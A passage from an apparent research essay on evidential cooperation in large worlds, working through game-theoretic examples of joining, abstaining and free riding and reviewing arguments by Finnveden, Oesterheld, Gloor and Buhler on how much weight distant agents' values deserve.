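If the loss is $1.80, or any other amount between $1.65 and $2, she benefits when others cooperate but should never join them, even if all nineteen always choose as she does. If the loss is above $2, their cooperation harms her, so a link between their decisions and hers is a further reason to abstain.

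Joining does not protect this player, because each C that someone else sends harms her just as much whether or not she sends one. The decision is harder for player k in Finnveden's three-player game, because k might gain something by joining.

### What k should do

In that game, i and j gain $2 each by cooperating with each other, and k loses $2. k can join them by pressing a third button, which costs k $1 and gives i and j $1 each. If i and j each send k 75 cents in return, k ends up at −$1.50 and they end up at $2.25 each, so all three do better than if the pair had cooperated without k. But if k presses the button and the other two don't cooperate, k loses $1 and gets nothing in return.

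| | i and j cooperate | i and j don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| k joins | −$1.50 | −$1 |
| k abstains | −$2 | $0 |

On average k gets −1 − 0.5p₁ dollars by joining and −2p₀ dollars by abstaining. Joining is therefore better only if

p₀ > 0.5 + p₁/4.

Suppose p₁ is 0.9, so the right-hand side is 0.725. If p₀ is 0.8, k expects to lose $1.45 by joining and $1.60 by abstaining, so k should join. If p₀ is 0.6 and the payoffs are unchanged, k expects to lose only $1.20 by abstaining, so k should abstain.

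Whether k should join depends on how strongly k's refusal indicates that i and j will refuse too. If they reason much as k does, k's refusal is evidence that they will also refuse, and the best outcome for k is that nobody presses a button. If they reason differently, they will probably cooperate anyway, and k only loses the payment by refusing. When p₀ and p₁ are equal, k should join if i and j are more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

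### What k has to believe

Finnveden sketches how k might argue for joining. The other two will cooperate with each other whatever k does, but if k helps them, that is evidence that they will send k money, so k can at least end up at −$1.50 instead of −$2. He doesn't know whether k could reasonably believe this, or how to build it into a general procedure. His own procedure assumes that if an agent doesn't cooperate, the others probably won't either. That gives most agents a reason to take part, but it gives k a reason to refuse, because k wants the others not to cooperate.

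His doubt seems justified, because k's argument requires that whether k joins is poor evidence about whether i and j cooperate with each other, but good evidence about whether they pay k. The calculation above simply assumed the second part, that i and j always pay k if they cooperate and k joins, and never pay if k abstains.

Let a be k's influence on whether the other two cooperate with each other, and b k's influence on whether they pay. Joining costs $1, raises the chance of a $2 loss by a, and raises the chance of a $1.50 payment by b. So k should join only if

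1.5b > 1 + 2a.

With p₁ at 0.9 and p₀ at 0.8, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the left-hand side is 1.35 and the right-hand side is 1.2. With p₀ at 0.6, the right-hand side rises to 1.6. If a and b are equal, k should never join, however strong the link. If both are zero, for example, the payment is equally likely either way and pressing the button wastes a dollar.

Oesterheld's rule that an act is evidence only about agents who share the reason for it suggests that a could be small while b is large. Player i cooperates with j because i gains more from j's help than it gives up to get it, and k has no partner like that. So k's choice is little evidence about what i and j do for each other. But i would pay k in the hope that k presses the button, and k would press it in the hope of being paid, so their reasons match. This makes the belief k needs less strange than it first looks, though it is still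 demanding, because b must be above 2/3 even when a is zero.

The same rule counts against refusing in order to discourage the others. Suppose k refuses because refusing would be good evidence that i and j won't cooperate. She is then accepting that her own choice can matter through what it indicates about other people's choices. If i and j accept this too, they will cooperate with each other, so refusing for this reason is some evidence of the cooperation k wants to avoid. Refusing out of a conviction that all acausal reasoning is a mistake would be better evidence that the others will refuse, but k can't adopt that conviction just to have the evidence.

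The other two also need a reason to pay. Each would send k 75 cents in the hope of getting $1, so each needs an influence on k above 0.75. A different payment might suit everyone better. In total, k must receive more than 1/b dollars, while i and j will each send at most $1 times their influence on k. Some payment satisfies all three only if b multiplied by that influence is above 1/2. If b and that influence are equal, each must be above about 0.71, even when a is zero, the most favourable case for k. Since i and j need an influence of only 1/3 on each other, they will cooperate across a wide range of influence levels at which no payment can bring k in.

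In his work on coalitions and bargaining, Treutlein leaves open whether anyone can rigorously justify an inference such as "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, others probably will too". The inference k needs is harder to justify, because k's part in the deal differs from everyone else's and k loses even if the deal works. If DiGiovanni is right that agents are linked much more closely to those who share their values, a and b are probably both small, and k should keep the dollar.

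### Can cooperators shut out an abstainer?

Distant agents can't observe whether a particular agent abstains, so they can't leave it out of their compromises for abstaining. This limits how they can apply Oesterheld's rule that cooperators can safely ignore agents who never cooperate superrationally. At most, they can estimate how common cooperation is among the holders of some set of values, and give those values more or less weight accordingly. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* proposes basing such weights on how many supporters of a value system are seriously interested in cooperating and how influential they are.

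One agent's abstention doesn't change anyone's estimate of how many agents with her values cooperate. It matters only as evidence that others who share her values are also abstaining, in which case a good estimate will be lower. The threat of exclusion can therefore add a lot to her reasons for joining if her choice is closely linked to those of like-minded agents, but it adds nothing if there is no such link to anyone.

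The rule also excludes fewer agents than one might expect, because an agent can count as a cooperator even if it can't help the others. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and thinks ordinary computation can't produce it. Luca believes some universes run like computer programs. Their inhabitants can reason about cooperation as well as he can, but he thinks they feel nothing. They can't help him, because nothing that happens in their universes matters to him, but he could promote what they want in his own universe while giving up little. Oesterheld thinks he should, because if Luca helps agents who can't repay him, that is evidence that others will do the same, including some who can help Luca.

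In another of Oesterheld's examples, people in universes with very simple laws have little reason to suspect that other universes exist, so they cooperate superrationally only with each other. Oesterheld thinks people in more complicated universes should still help them. The helpers are probably unaware of some value systems too, and would like the holders of those values to help them anyway.

The rule doesn't exclude an agent like k, who accepts the argument for cooperating but turns down one bad deal. But Oesterheld also says there is no point in helping an agent whose values do better without any trade, and k is such an agent in the three-player game. An agent who faces many games would probably gain from some of them, so it would be a mistake to judge her by the one in which she has most reason to refuse.

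Oesterheld thinks any narrower exclusion is risky. He discusses agents whose goals don't divide neatly by region, such as those who care about average happiness across the universe. If a cooperator left them out because they were inconvenient to include, she would have evidence that agents like her leave out whoever is inconvenient, and she may be inconvenient for some other agent to include. This risk doesn't depend on retaliation, since the agents she ignores will never find out.

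### What free riders get anyway

Even a perfect rule for excluding abstainers can't stop an abstainer from benefiting when cooperators make something she values. For instance, one of the million galaxy owners can keep her simulations and still benefit from every flourishing civilisation that the others create. Forethought calls this free-rider problem "surprisingly hard to escape", even with better technology for making deals.

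A fairly weak link between the owners' choices is enough to remove the temptation to free ride. An owner who switches from simulations she values a thousand times as much as the shared good gives up the equivalent of 999 galaxies of that good. If p is her influence on each of the other owners, she can expect 999,999 × p more galaxies of it from them. She should switch if p is above about 0.001. Below that, she does better by free riding, and so does every other owner in her position.

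An agent may also be tempted to free ride when many others already represent her values, since her own contribution may seem unnecessary. To test this reasoning, suppose Alice, one of Finnveden's paperclip maximisers, considers staying out of the earlier exchange, in which a million paperclip maximisers and a million staple maximisers trade at 2.5 staples per paperclip.

If nobody's decision is linked to hers, she is right to abstain, because she saves one paperclip and still gets the paperclips that the staple maximisers make. But with the influences assumed earlier, 0.2 on each of the other paperclip maximisers and 0.1 on each staple maximiser, she would save one paperclip and lose about 50,000. If her influence on each of the other paperclip maximisers stays twice her influence on each staple maximiser, free riding is worthwhile only when her influence on each staple maximiser is below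 about two in a million.

She should also abstain if her influence on her own kind is more than 2.5 times her influence on the staple maximisers. But then she isn't free riding. She should expect many other paperclip maximisers to abstain with her and be pleased about it, because the exchange was bad for paperclips.

So an agent can rely on others to represent her values only if they decide differently from her. That assumption is awkward for people who share her values, especially if DiGiovanni is right about which agents' decisions are closely linked.

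Pretending to cooperate doesn't help either. Oesterheld points out that people can benefit from merely looking cooperative to their neighbours, because the rewards depend on what others see, but this doesn't work between agents who can't observe each other. A person who talks about compromise but does little for anyone else's values has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. CLR gives the example of someone who plans to work on a rare value system if a die lands on six five times in a row, but who wouldn't actually do it. The chance of five sixes is 1 in 7,776, so her insincerity will almost certainly never show. It still weakens or removes the benefit she hoped to get from the promise, because she should expect others' promises to be equally insincere.

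Oesterheld goes further and argues that worrying about cheats wastes effort, and that similar agents will waste it too. That seems right for an ordinary cooperator, but it doesn't address k's concern. Cheats are no threat to k, who could instead lose a good deal if i and j cooperate with each other.

### Cooperating with some opponents only

An agent who doubts that a general compromise is good for her might cooperate with a few opponents and ignore the rest. This looks like the narrow exclusion that Oesterheld warns against, but CLR's commentary defends one version of it, cooperating mostly with value systems one already knows. If distant civilisations follow the same rule, they will mostly help the value systems they know, which CLR considers reasonable and efficient.

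Leaving out strangers needn't reduce an agent's gains. Each additional partner may help her, but every partner then has to divide its attention among more value systems, so she gets a smaller share from each. Working out how to help three value systems also takes much less time than working out how to help three hundred, which matters because real agents have limited computing power. CLR concedes that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would include everyone, because some rare opportunities for trade would otherwise go to waste.

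Familiarity is a better criterion than "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", since every agent knows some values better than others, but it is not quite neutral. CLR expects simple views, such as versions of utilitarianism, to be known in many places and parochial ones in few. Someone with parochial values should therefore expect to lose from this rule, which gives them a reason to reject it that a utilitarian lacks. This makes a utilitarian's acceptance poor evidence that someone with parochial values will also accept.

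CLR calls the general mistake "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you follow. CLR imagines two groups, the Straightforwardists, who want roughly what most cooperators want, and the Complicatedists, who gain little from popular projects. The Straightforwardists are tempted to think crudely about the compromise and to expect others to be just as crude, which would benefit the Straightforwardists. The Complicatedists are afraid of being overlooked, so they take extraordinary care that no value system is ever harmed, and hope that others will be as careful. Both groups are wrong about what the others will do, because each group's rule came from its own situation and agents in a different situation won't arrive at it.

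The Complicatedists can also go wrong by trusting others too much. They might support a popular project that is slightly bad by their own values because they expect others to be equally conscientious, so that someone well placed to help Complicatedism will do so. But if they never look for unpopular values that they are well placed to help, they have little reason to expect anyone else to look. Agents who like the popular project have even less reason to search for alternatives. CLR warns that some value systems could lose in expectation from such a careless compromise. It tentatively suggests that the safest kind of cooperation is to support projects that several value systems already favour, and notes that this is worse for values that benefit little from those projects.

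An agent can also be selective by refusing only those exchanges in which the opposition is too strong. For the two large groups described earlier, with m = 3 and a relative influence of 0.5, that means refusing when θ is above 0.2. The other group will probably refuse as well, but neither loses anything, because both expected the exchange to leave them worse off. This kind of selectivity avoids the problem of mutual exclusion completely, as long as the dislike is mutual.

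A policy of refusing to help with goods one dislikes often won't suit all agents equally. Suppose an agent dislikes 10% of the goods that other agents want, while 60% of those agents dislike the good she wants. If everyone follows the policy, she avoids helping 10% of the others but loses the help of 60%. An agent with the opposite figures would welcome the same policy, so neither agent's attitude to it is much evidence of the other's. The agent whose good is widely disliked would do better to look for a policy of judging exchanges by how much each side gains and loses.

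Jim Buhler suggests a more thorough way to choose whom to cooperate with. He treats the choice as a vast number of separate prisoner's dilemmas, one with each other agent in the universe. Ideally, an agent would start each one by assuming that her decision isn't linked to the other agent's, look for reasons to think otherwise, and cooperate only if the estimated link and the payoffs justify it. He accepts that nobody could do this case by case, but thinks a practical method should approximate it. He worries that an agent who helps others too freely will be a "sucker" who makes sacrifices for agents whose decisions aren't linked to hers.

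That is a sensible precaution against wasted generosity, but it doesn't account for outsiders. When i considers only its two-player game with j, its calculation leaves out the dollar that k loses.

A series of two-player deals can leave everyone worse off if each agent is sometimes the third party. Suppose any two of ten agents can make a deal that earns each of them $2 and costs each of the other eight $0.60. If every pair makes its deal, each agent gains $18 from her own nine deals and loses $21.60 from the other 36, so she ends up $3.60 worse off than if nobody had made any deals.

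Each agent has to decide whether to join or abstain when the others may make deals without her. Suppose the other nine will either all make deals or all refuse, and that offering a deal to someone who refuses it costs nothing. Let p₁ be the probability that the others make deals given that she joins, and p₀ the probability that they do given that she abstains. Joining then costs her 3.6p₁ dollars on average, and abstaining costs her 21.6p₀ dollars. If p₁ is 0.9, she should abstain only if p₀ is below 0.15, so her refusal would have to be very strong evidence that the others will refuse.

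She has a better chance of that than k does. All ten agents are in the same position, so her reason for refusing applies equally to the others, whereas i and j had no reason to share k's objection. If the ten think enough alike, they can all give up their deals. But if they are even moderately independent, each does best by continuing to make deals that together leave all ten worse off.

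## What would change for people with contested moral views?

In Oesterheld's example, a suffering reducer can add either 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents who value art, science and happy lives. She doesn't value those things, so if nobody else's decision is linked to hers, she should take the 1 unit.

Someone who wants to reduce suffering serves her own values by helping art only if she believes that many art lovers live elsewhere in the universe, that they can relieve a lot of suffering at little cost to art, that they care what happens in her world, and that her choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose art lovers and suffering reducers are equally common, and each can give up 1 unit of their own good to produce 100 of the other's. She should then help if her acausal influence on each art lover is more than a hundredth of her influence on each other suffering reducer.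 If suffering reducers are ten times as common, it must be more than a tenth.

This assumes she is indifferent to the society she would create. Oesterheld describes its members as happy, but a real society of artists and explorers would probably include some people who are ill, lonely or afraid. The table shows how the answer changes if she counts those lives as bad. Relative influence is her influence on lovers of art divided by her influence on other suffering reducers. The two groups are again the same size.

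| Suffering in the new society, in her units | Her total loss if she creates it | Relative influence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 |

She might do better by creating a different society. With a relative influence of 0.3, she can expect only about 30 units in return for a society that costs her side 50. A gentler design that is worth 80 units to the lovers of art and contains only 4 units of suffering would cost her side 5. Even if the lovers of art likewise reduced their help to 80 units, she could expect about 24 in return.

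### Campaigning for a moral view

People whose moral views are contested often try to change other people's minds. Oesterheld compares this to a tug-of-war. When someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering campaigns for her view, distant people who care unusually little about it will probably pull their own societies the other way, if their decisions are linked to hers.

Finnveden makes a similar argument in *Implications of ECL* about two factions, A and B. A supporter of A can either compete for influence or work on something both factions want, such as preventing a disaster. A supporter of B faces the same choice on a distant planet. If both choose the common project, each faction loses some influence on one planet and gains some on the other, and both get more of what they agree on. Rebecca and Christopher, the two donors in the gun debate, needed an agreement to stop cancelling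 each other out, but these supporters only need their decisions to be correlated.

How far they should cut back depends on the strength of that link. Suppose a campaign is worth 1 to its own side and costs the other side 1, while the common project is worth s to both. With equal groups and a relative influence of r, a supporter should switch if

s > (1 − r)/(1 + r).

At r = 0.5, the common project only has to be worth a third as much to her as the campaign. At r = 0.1, it has to be worth about 82% as much, so the argument hardly affects a campaigner with such a weak link to her opponents.

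Finnveden accepts the argument but sees little use for it at present. It seems to him that the competitions that could matter most for the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, aren't mainly about values that apply across the universe. He does think the argument should make someone devoted to spreading one such view, like hedonistic utilitarianism, somewhat more welcoming to other such views.

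Oesterheld recommends promoting concerns that many cooperators are likely to share. In his example, the members of a group all care about justice, welfare and freedom, but each also has private interests and tribal loyalties. Moving resources from private concerns to shared ones can benefit everyone. He therefore favours extending moral concern beyond one's own nation or species, since distant agents have no reason to prefer Japan to the United States. Although he is mainly a utilitarian, he also favours pluralism, because most cooperators presumably care about more than welfare.

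These recommendations favor some values over others. Oesterheld acknowledges that agents who have only idiosyncratic concerns lose when resources move to shared ones. He gives such concerns little weight partly because their opposites are often just as common. Marxism and Islam, for example, are each liked and disliked by many people. Someone with a rare view that nobody opposes could reasonably object that this reason doesn't apply to her.

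Oesterheld notes that people often support moral reflection because they expect their own view to win, so encouraging it may be a less fair alternative than it looks. Those expectations can't all be right, and debate may also polarise people. He makes no recommendation on many of the most contested questions, because he thinks too little is known about distant values to say whether cooperators should campaign for or against abortion, the death penalty or mass surveillance.

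Oesterheld is more confident that cooperators should seek peace with opponents nearby. Take the two neighbours in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each act of cooperation raises their combined payoff by 1. Suppose one of them starts to cooperate superrationally, and the other's values are as common among distant cooperators as his own. The cooperator should count both payoffs equally, so in a single round he should cooperate whatever his neighbour does. But if they play repeatedly, his neighbour does best by always defecting. Oesterheld suggests that the cooperator might punish defection to some extent, as successful players do in ordinary repeated dilemmas.

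### Gloor's rules of thumb

Nobody could work out a full compromise utility function before every decision. Lukas Gloor, who wrote the CLR commentaries on Oesterheld's paper, proposes simpler "cooperation heuristics" that approximate it. His basic example is to greatly advance other cooperators' values when this sacrifices little of one's own, and to avoid harming their values for a comparatively small gain. He considers this rule hard to get wrong but vague, and thinks it would miss many possible gains.

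In his fuller procedure, people start with the values found on Earth, weighted by their supporters' interest and influence. They then correct for accidents of history, perhaps using surveys of moral intuitions, and ask each view's supporters what would help them most. They revise the resulting projects to do less harm to other values, and give extra weight to any view that loses a lot in the revision. Each person takes on the work she is best suited to compared with other cooperators on Earth, choosing by lottery if several projects fit. She might also spend an hour a month thinking about how to help a value system picked at random.

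Only some of these rules protect a minority from serious harm.

| Rule | What it does for a minority | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming others for a small gain | Prevents careless harm | Allows harm that brings large gains |
| Revise projects to do less harm | Can make a popular project tolerable | Applies only if the change is cheap enough |
| Give extra weight to views that lose out | Can stop a popular project that is very bad for a few | Somebody has to notice the loss |
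| Favour projects that many views support | Nothing, if the minority objects to them | Can make the harm worse |
| Study a randomly chosen view | Brings rare views occasional help | Doesn't rule out harm |

Among 100 groups of equal size, a project might benefit 99 by 1 each and harm the last by 50. With equal weights, the total gain exceeds the loss by 49. If the harmed group's loss counts double, the sum is −1 and the project does not go ahead. The basic rule gives no clear answer. A member of the majority who considers only her own group's gain of 1 will hold back, but one who acts for all 99 groups may decide that the gain is large enough.

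So extra weight offers a minority the most protection, but not a veto. A project worth 2 to each of the 99 would go ahead even if the last group's losses counted double. The weights also depend on people's judgement. Gloor admits that biases could enter at many steps, but hopes that people who sincerely try to be impartial will err in a view's favour as often as against it. That hope is least convincing for a view that most people dislike, because their errors will probably tend to go against it.

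Gloor also warns against treating opponents on Earth as the partners in the acausal exchange. Their decisions may not be linked to one's own, and checking whether they return a favour may break any link that exists. Their values still matter because agents elsewhere may share them.

### How much weight should an opponent's values get?

Finnveden has tried to quantify this for two groups that prioritize the far future, one that mainly wants to bring about good things and one that mainly wants to prevent bad things, usually suffering. He thinks each group should help the other greatly when it can do so while giving up little, choose work somewhat more by skill and less by values, and avoid projects that would seriously set back the other's goals. The case for cooperating is stronger for these groups than for most because both already include people who think about evidential cooperation in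 large worlds (ECL) in similar ways.

He estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. The argument for ECL is much the same for both groups, which suggests a higher figure. But a person already knows a lot about how people in general respond to such arguments, so her own choice may be evidence mainly about people who are especially similar to her, who may well share her values.

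At exactly 10%, the suffering reducer should create the new society if she counts less than about 9 units of suffering in it. As a first approximation, Chi and Aldred suggest helping other cooperators' values whenever one can do so more efficiently than one can help one's own. This simpler rule assumes a relative influence well above 0.1, because at that level, with two equal groups, helping serves the helper's values only if it is more than ten times as efficient.

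Concern about suffering may also be more common in the universe than any one detailed vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents share a person's view of suffering as share her vision, but her influence on each is half as strong on average, Finnveden calculates that work against suffering becomes five times as valuable to her. He says he has thought about this implication less than any other on his list.

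The existence of aliens gives Finnveden a reason to worry slightly less about human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might settle some of the space humans would have used. He roughly estimates that only a third of that space would be beyond the aliens' reach, and that there is a one in three chance that intelligent life would not evolve on Earth again. On average, about a tenth of the space would then stay empty. So even someone who cared as much about alien values as their own would keep about a tenth of their reason to prevent extinction. Finnveden expects the reason to prevent extinction to shrink by less than half, because ECL probably doesn't justify caring that much about aliens.

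Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, models how much a benefit to a randomly chosen civilisation should count compared with an equal benefit to one's own values. Without ECL, it counts for f, the average overlap between that civilisation's values and one's own. With ECL, it counts for

f + (1 − f) × r,

where r is again relative influence. He puts f at about 18%. This combines a one in three chance that he will settle on simple values, which a third of civilisations would share, with a two in three chance of complex values that overlap with others' by 10%. With r at one third, the weight rises to about 45%, or 2.5 times as much. He calls these numbers terrible and guesses that the true factor is somewhere between 1.5 and 10.

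The model leaves out opposed values, because overlap in it is never below zero. Suppose 30% of civilisations share a person's values completely, and she counts each unit of benefit to the other 70% as a loss of 0.5. The average overlap is then −0.05. Each civilisation that helps others at random makes the universe slightly worse on average by her values, so closer links increase the harm. She would need a policy of helping in ways she objects to less.

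Finnveden developed the model to assess ways of making misaligned AI treat distant civilisations better. By misaligned AI he means AI whose values differ greatly from those its makers intended. He says it is more speculative whether people should also benefit the values of distant misaligned AIs, because these AIs' minds and choices probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. A human decision is therefore less likely to be evidence about what the AIs choose. Even if ECL does favour helping them, he doesn't think this would greatly reduce the value of alignment work.

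However, it might be worth building AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it has values or inclinations that distant AIs would welcome. He finds it very hard to tell which of these changes would do more good than harm. In the model, including distant AIs would at most double the value of helping civilisations in general. He doesn't expect AIs to control many more civilisations than evolved species do, and the case for cooperating with AIs is weaker.

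### Do people know enough to help?

Jim Buhler argued in 2023 that people should set their priorities as if they had never heard of ECL. For ECL to change what a person does, some agents whose decisions are linked to hers must have different values. She must be able to find out what those values are and how common each is, and she must know how she can serve them. Buhler focuses on whether she can find out the values and how common they are, and says he hasn't examined the other conditions carefully.

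He has already argued that agents who decide alike probably have a common origin and similar values. He adds that the exceptions won't be typical of cooperators in general, because only a few unusual histories would lead someone to different values but the same decisions. Small accidents can change how a mind develops, so discovering what these agents want might require extremely accurate simulations. He rejects the reply that people could just do a few easy, obvious favours, because without that knowledge they are more likely to waste their effort than to gain anything.

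Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection. People don't know how common their own values are in the universe either, and they can see that others on Earth disagree with them, so they have no reason to assume that their own values are more common than others. Gloor likewise suggests starting with what we can observe. He compares the Earth to a randomly chosen television channel, which probably resembles at least some other channels.

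How much a mistake about another agent's values matters depends partly on how values are distributed. Oesterheld imagines a map on which similar values lie close together. If agents' values fill a region of the map fairly evenly, help aimed at slightly the wrong values still benefits somebody nearby. If they form small, isolated clusters, it may benefit no one. When values are opposed, a mistake can do harm. A distant helper who thinks that suffering reducers simply love animals might fill a planet with wildlife, much of which would starve or be eaten.

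A rough calculation shows how accurate the guesses have to be. Suppose the suffering reducer and the art lovers each understand the other well enough that their help succeeds with probability q, and that her relative influence is 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| She is indifferent to the new society, and failed help does nothing | 10% |
| As above, but failed help from the lovers of art causes her a loss of 50 | 40% |
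| She counts 4 units of suffering in the new society, and failed help does nothing | 50% |

Rough heuristics can therefore be good enough when each side gives up little by helping, the benefit is very large and neither side objects to what the other wants. They are much less reliable between opponents. If DiGiovanni is right about how closely agents are linked to those who share their values, even perfect knowledge may not help. At a relative influence of 0.01, the suffering reducer would at best break even.

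Buhler could reply that the chance of success is far below 10%. But if a common origin links agents' decisions, as he argues, some partners who disagree with her may come from societies like hers and hold values similar to ones she can study on Earth. He allows only for partners who roughly share her values or whose values are very hard to predict.

Some useful steps require little knowledge of distant agents' values. Oesterheld suggests researching those values and preparing better-informed successors to cooperate. Avoiding harm is also easier than helping, because opponents on Earth can say what they object to. But if a person doubts that anyone whose decisions correlate with hers shares those objections, she would have reason to give up only small gains to respect them.
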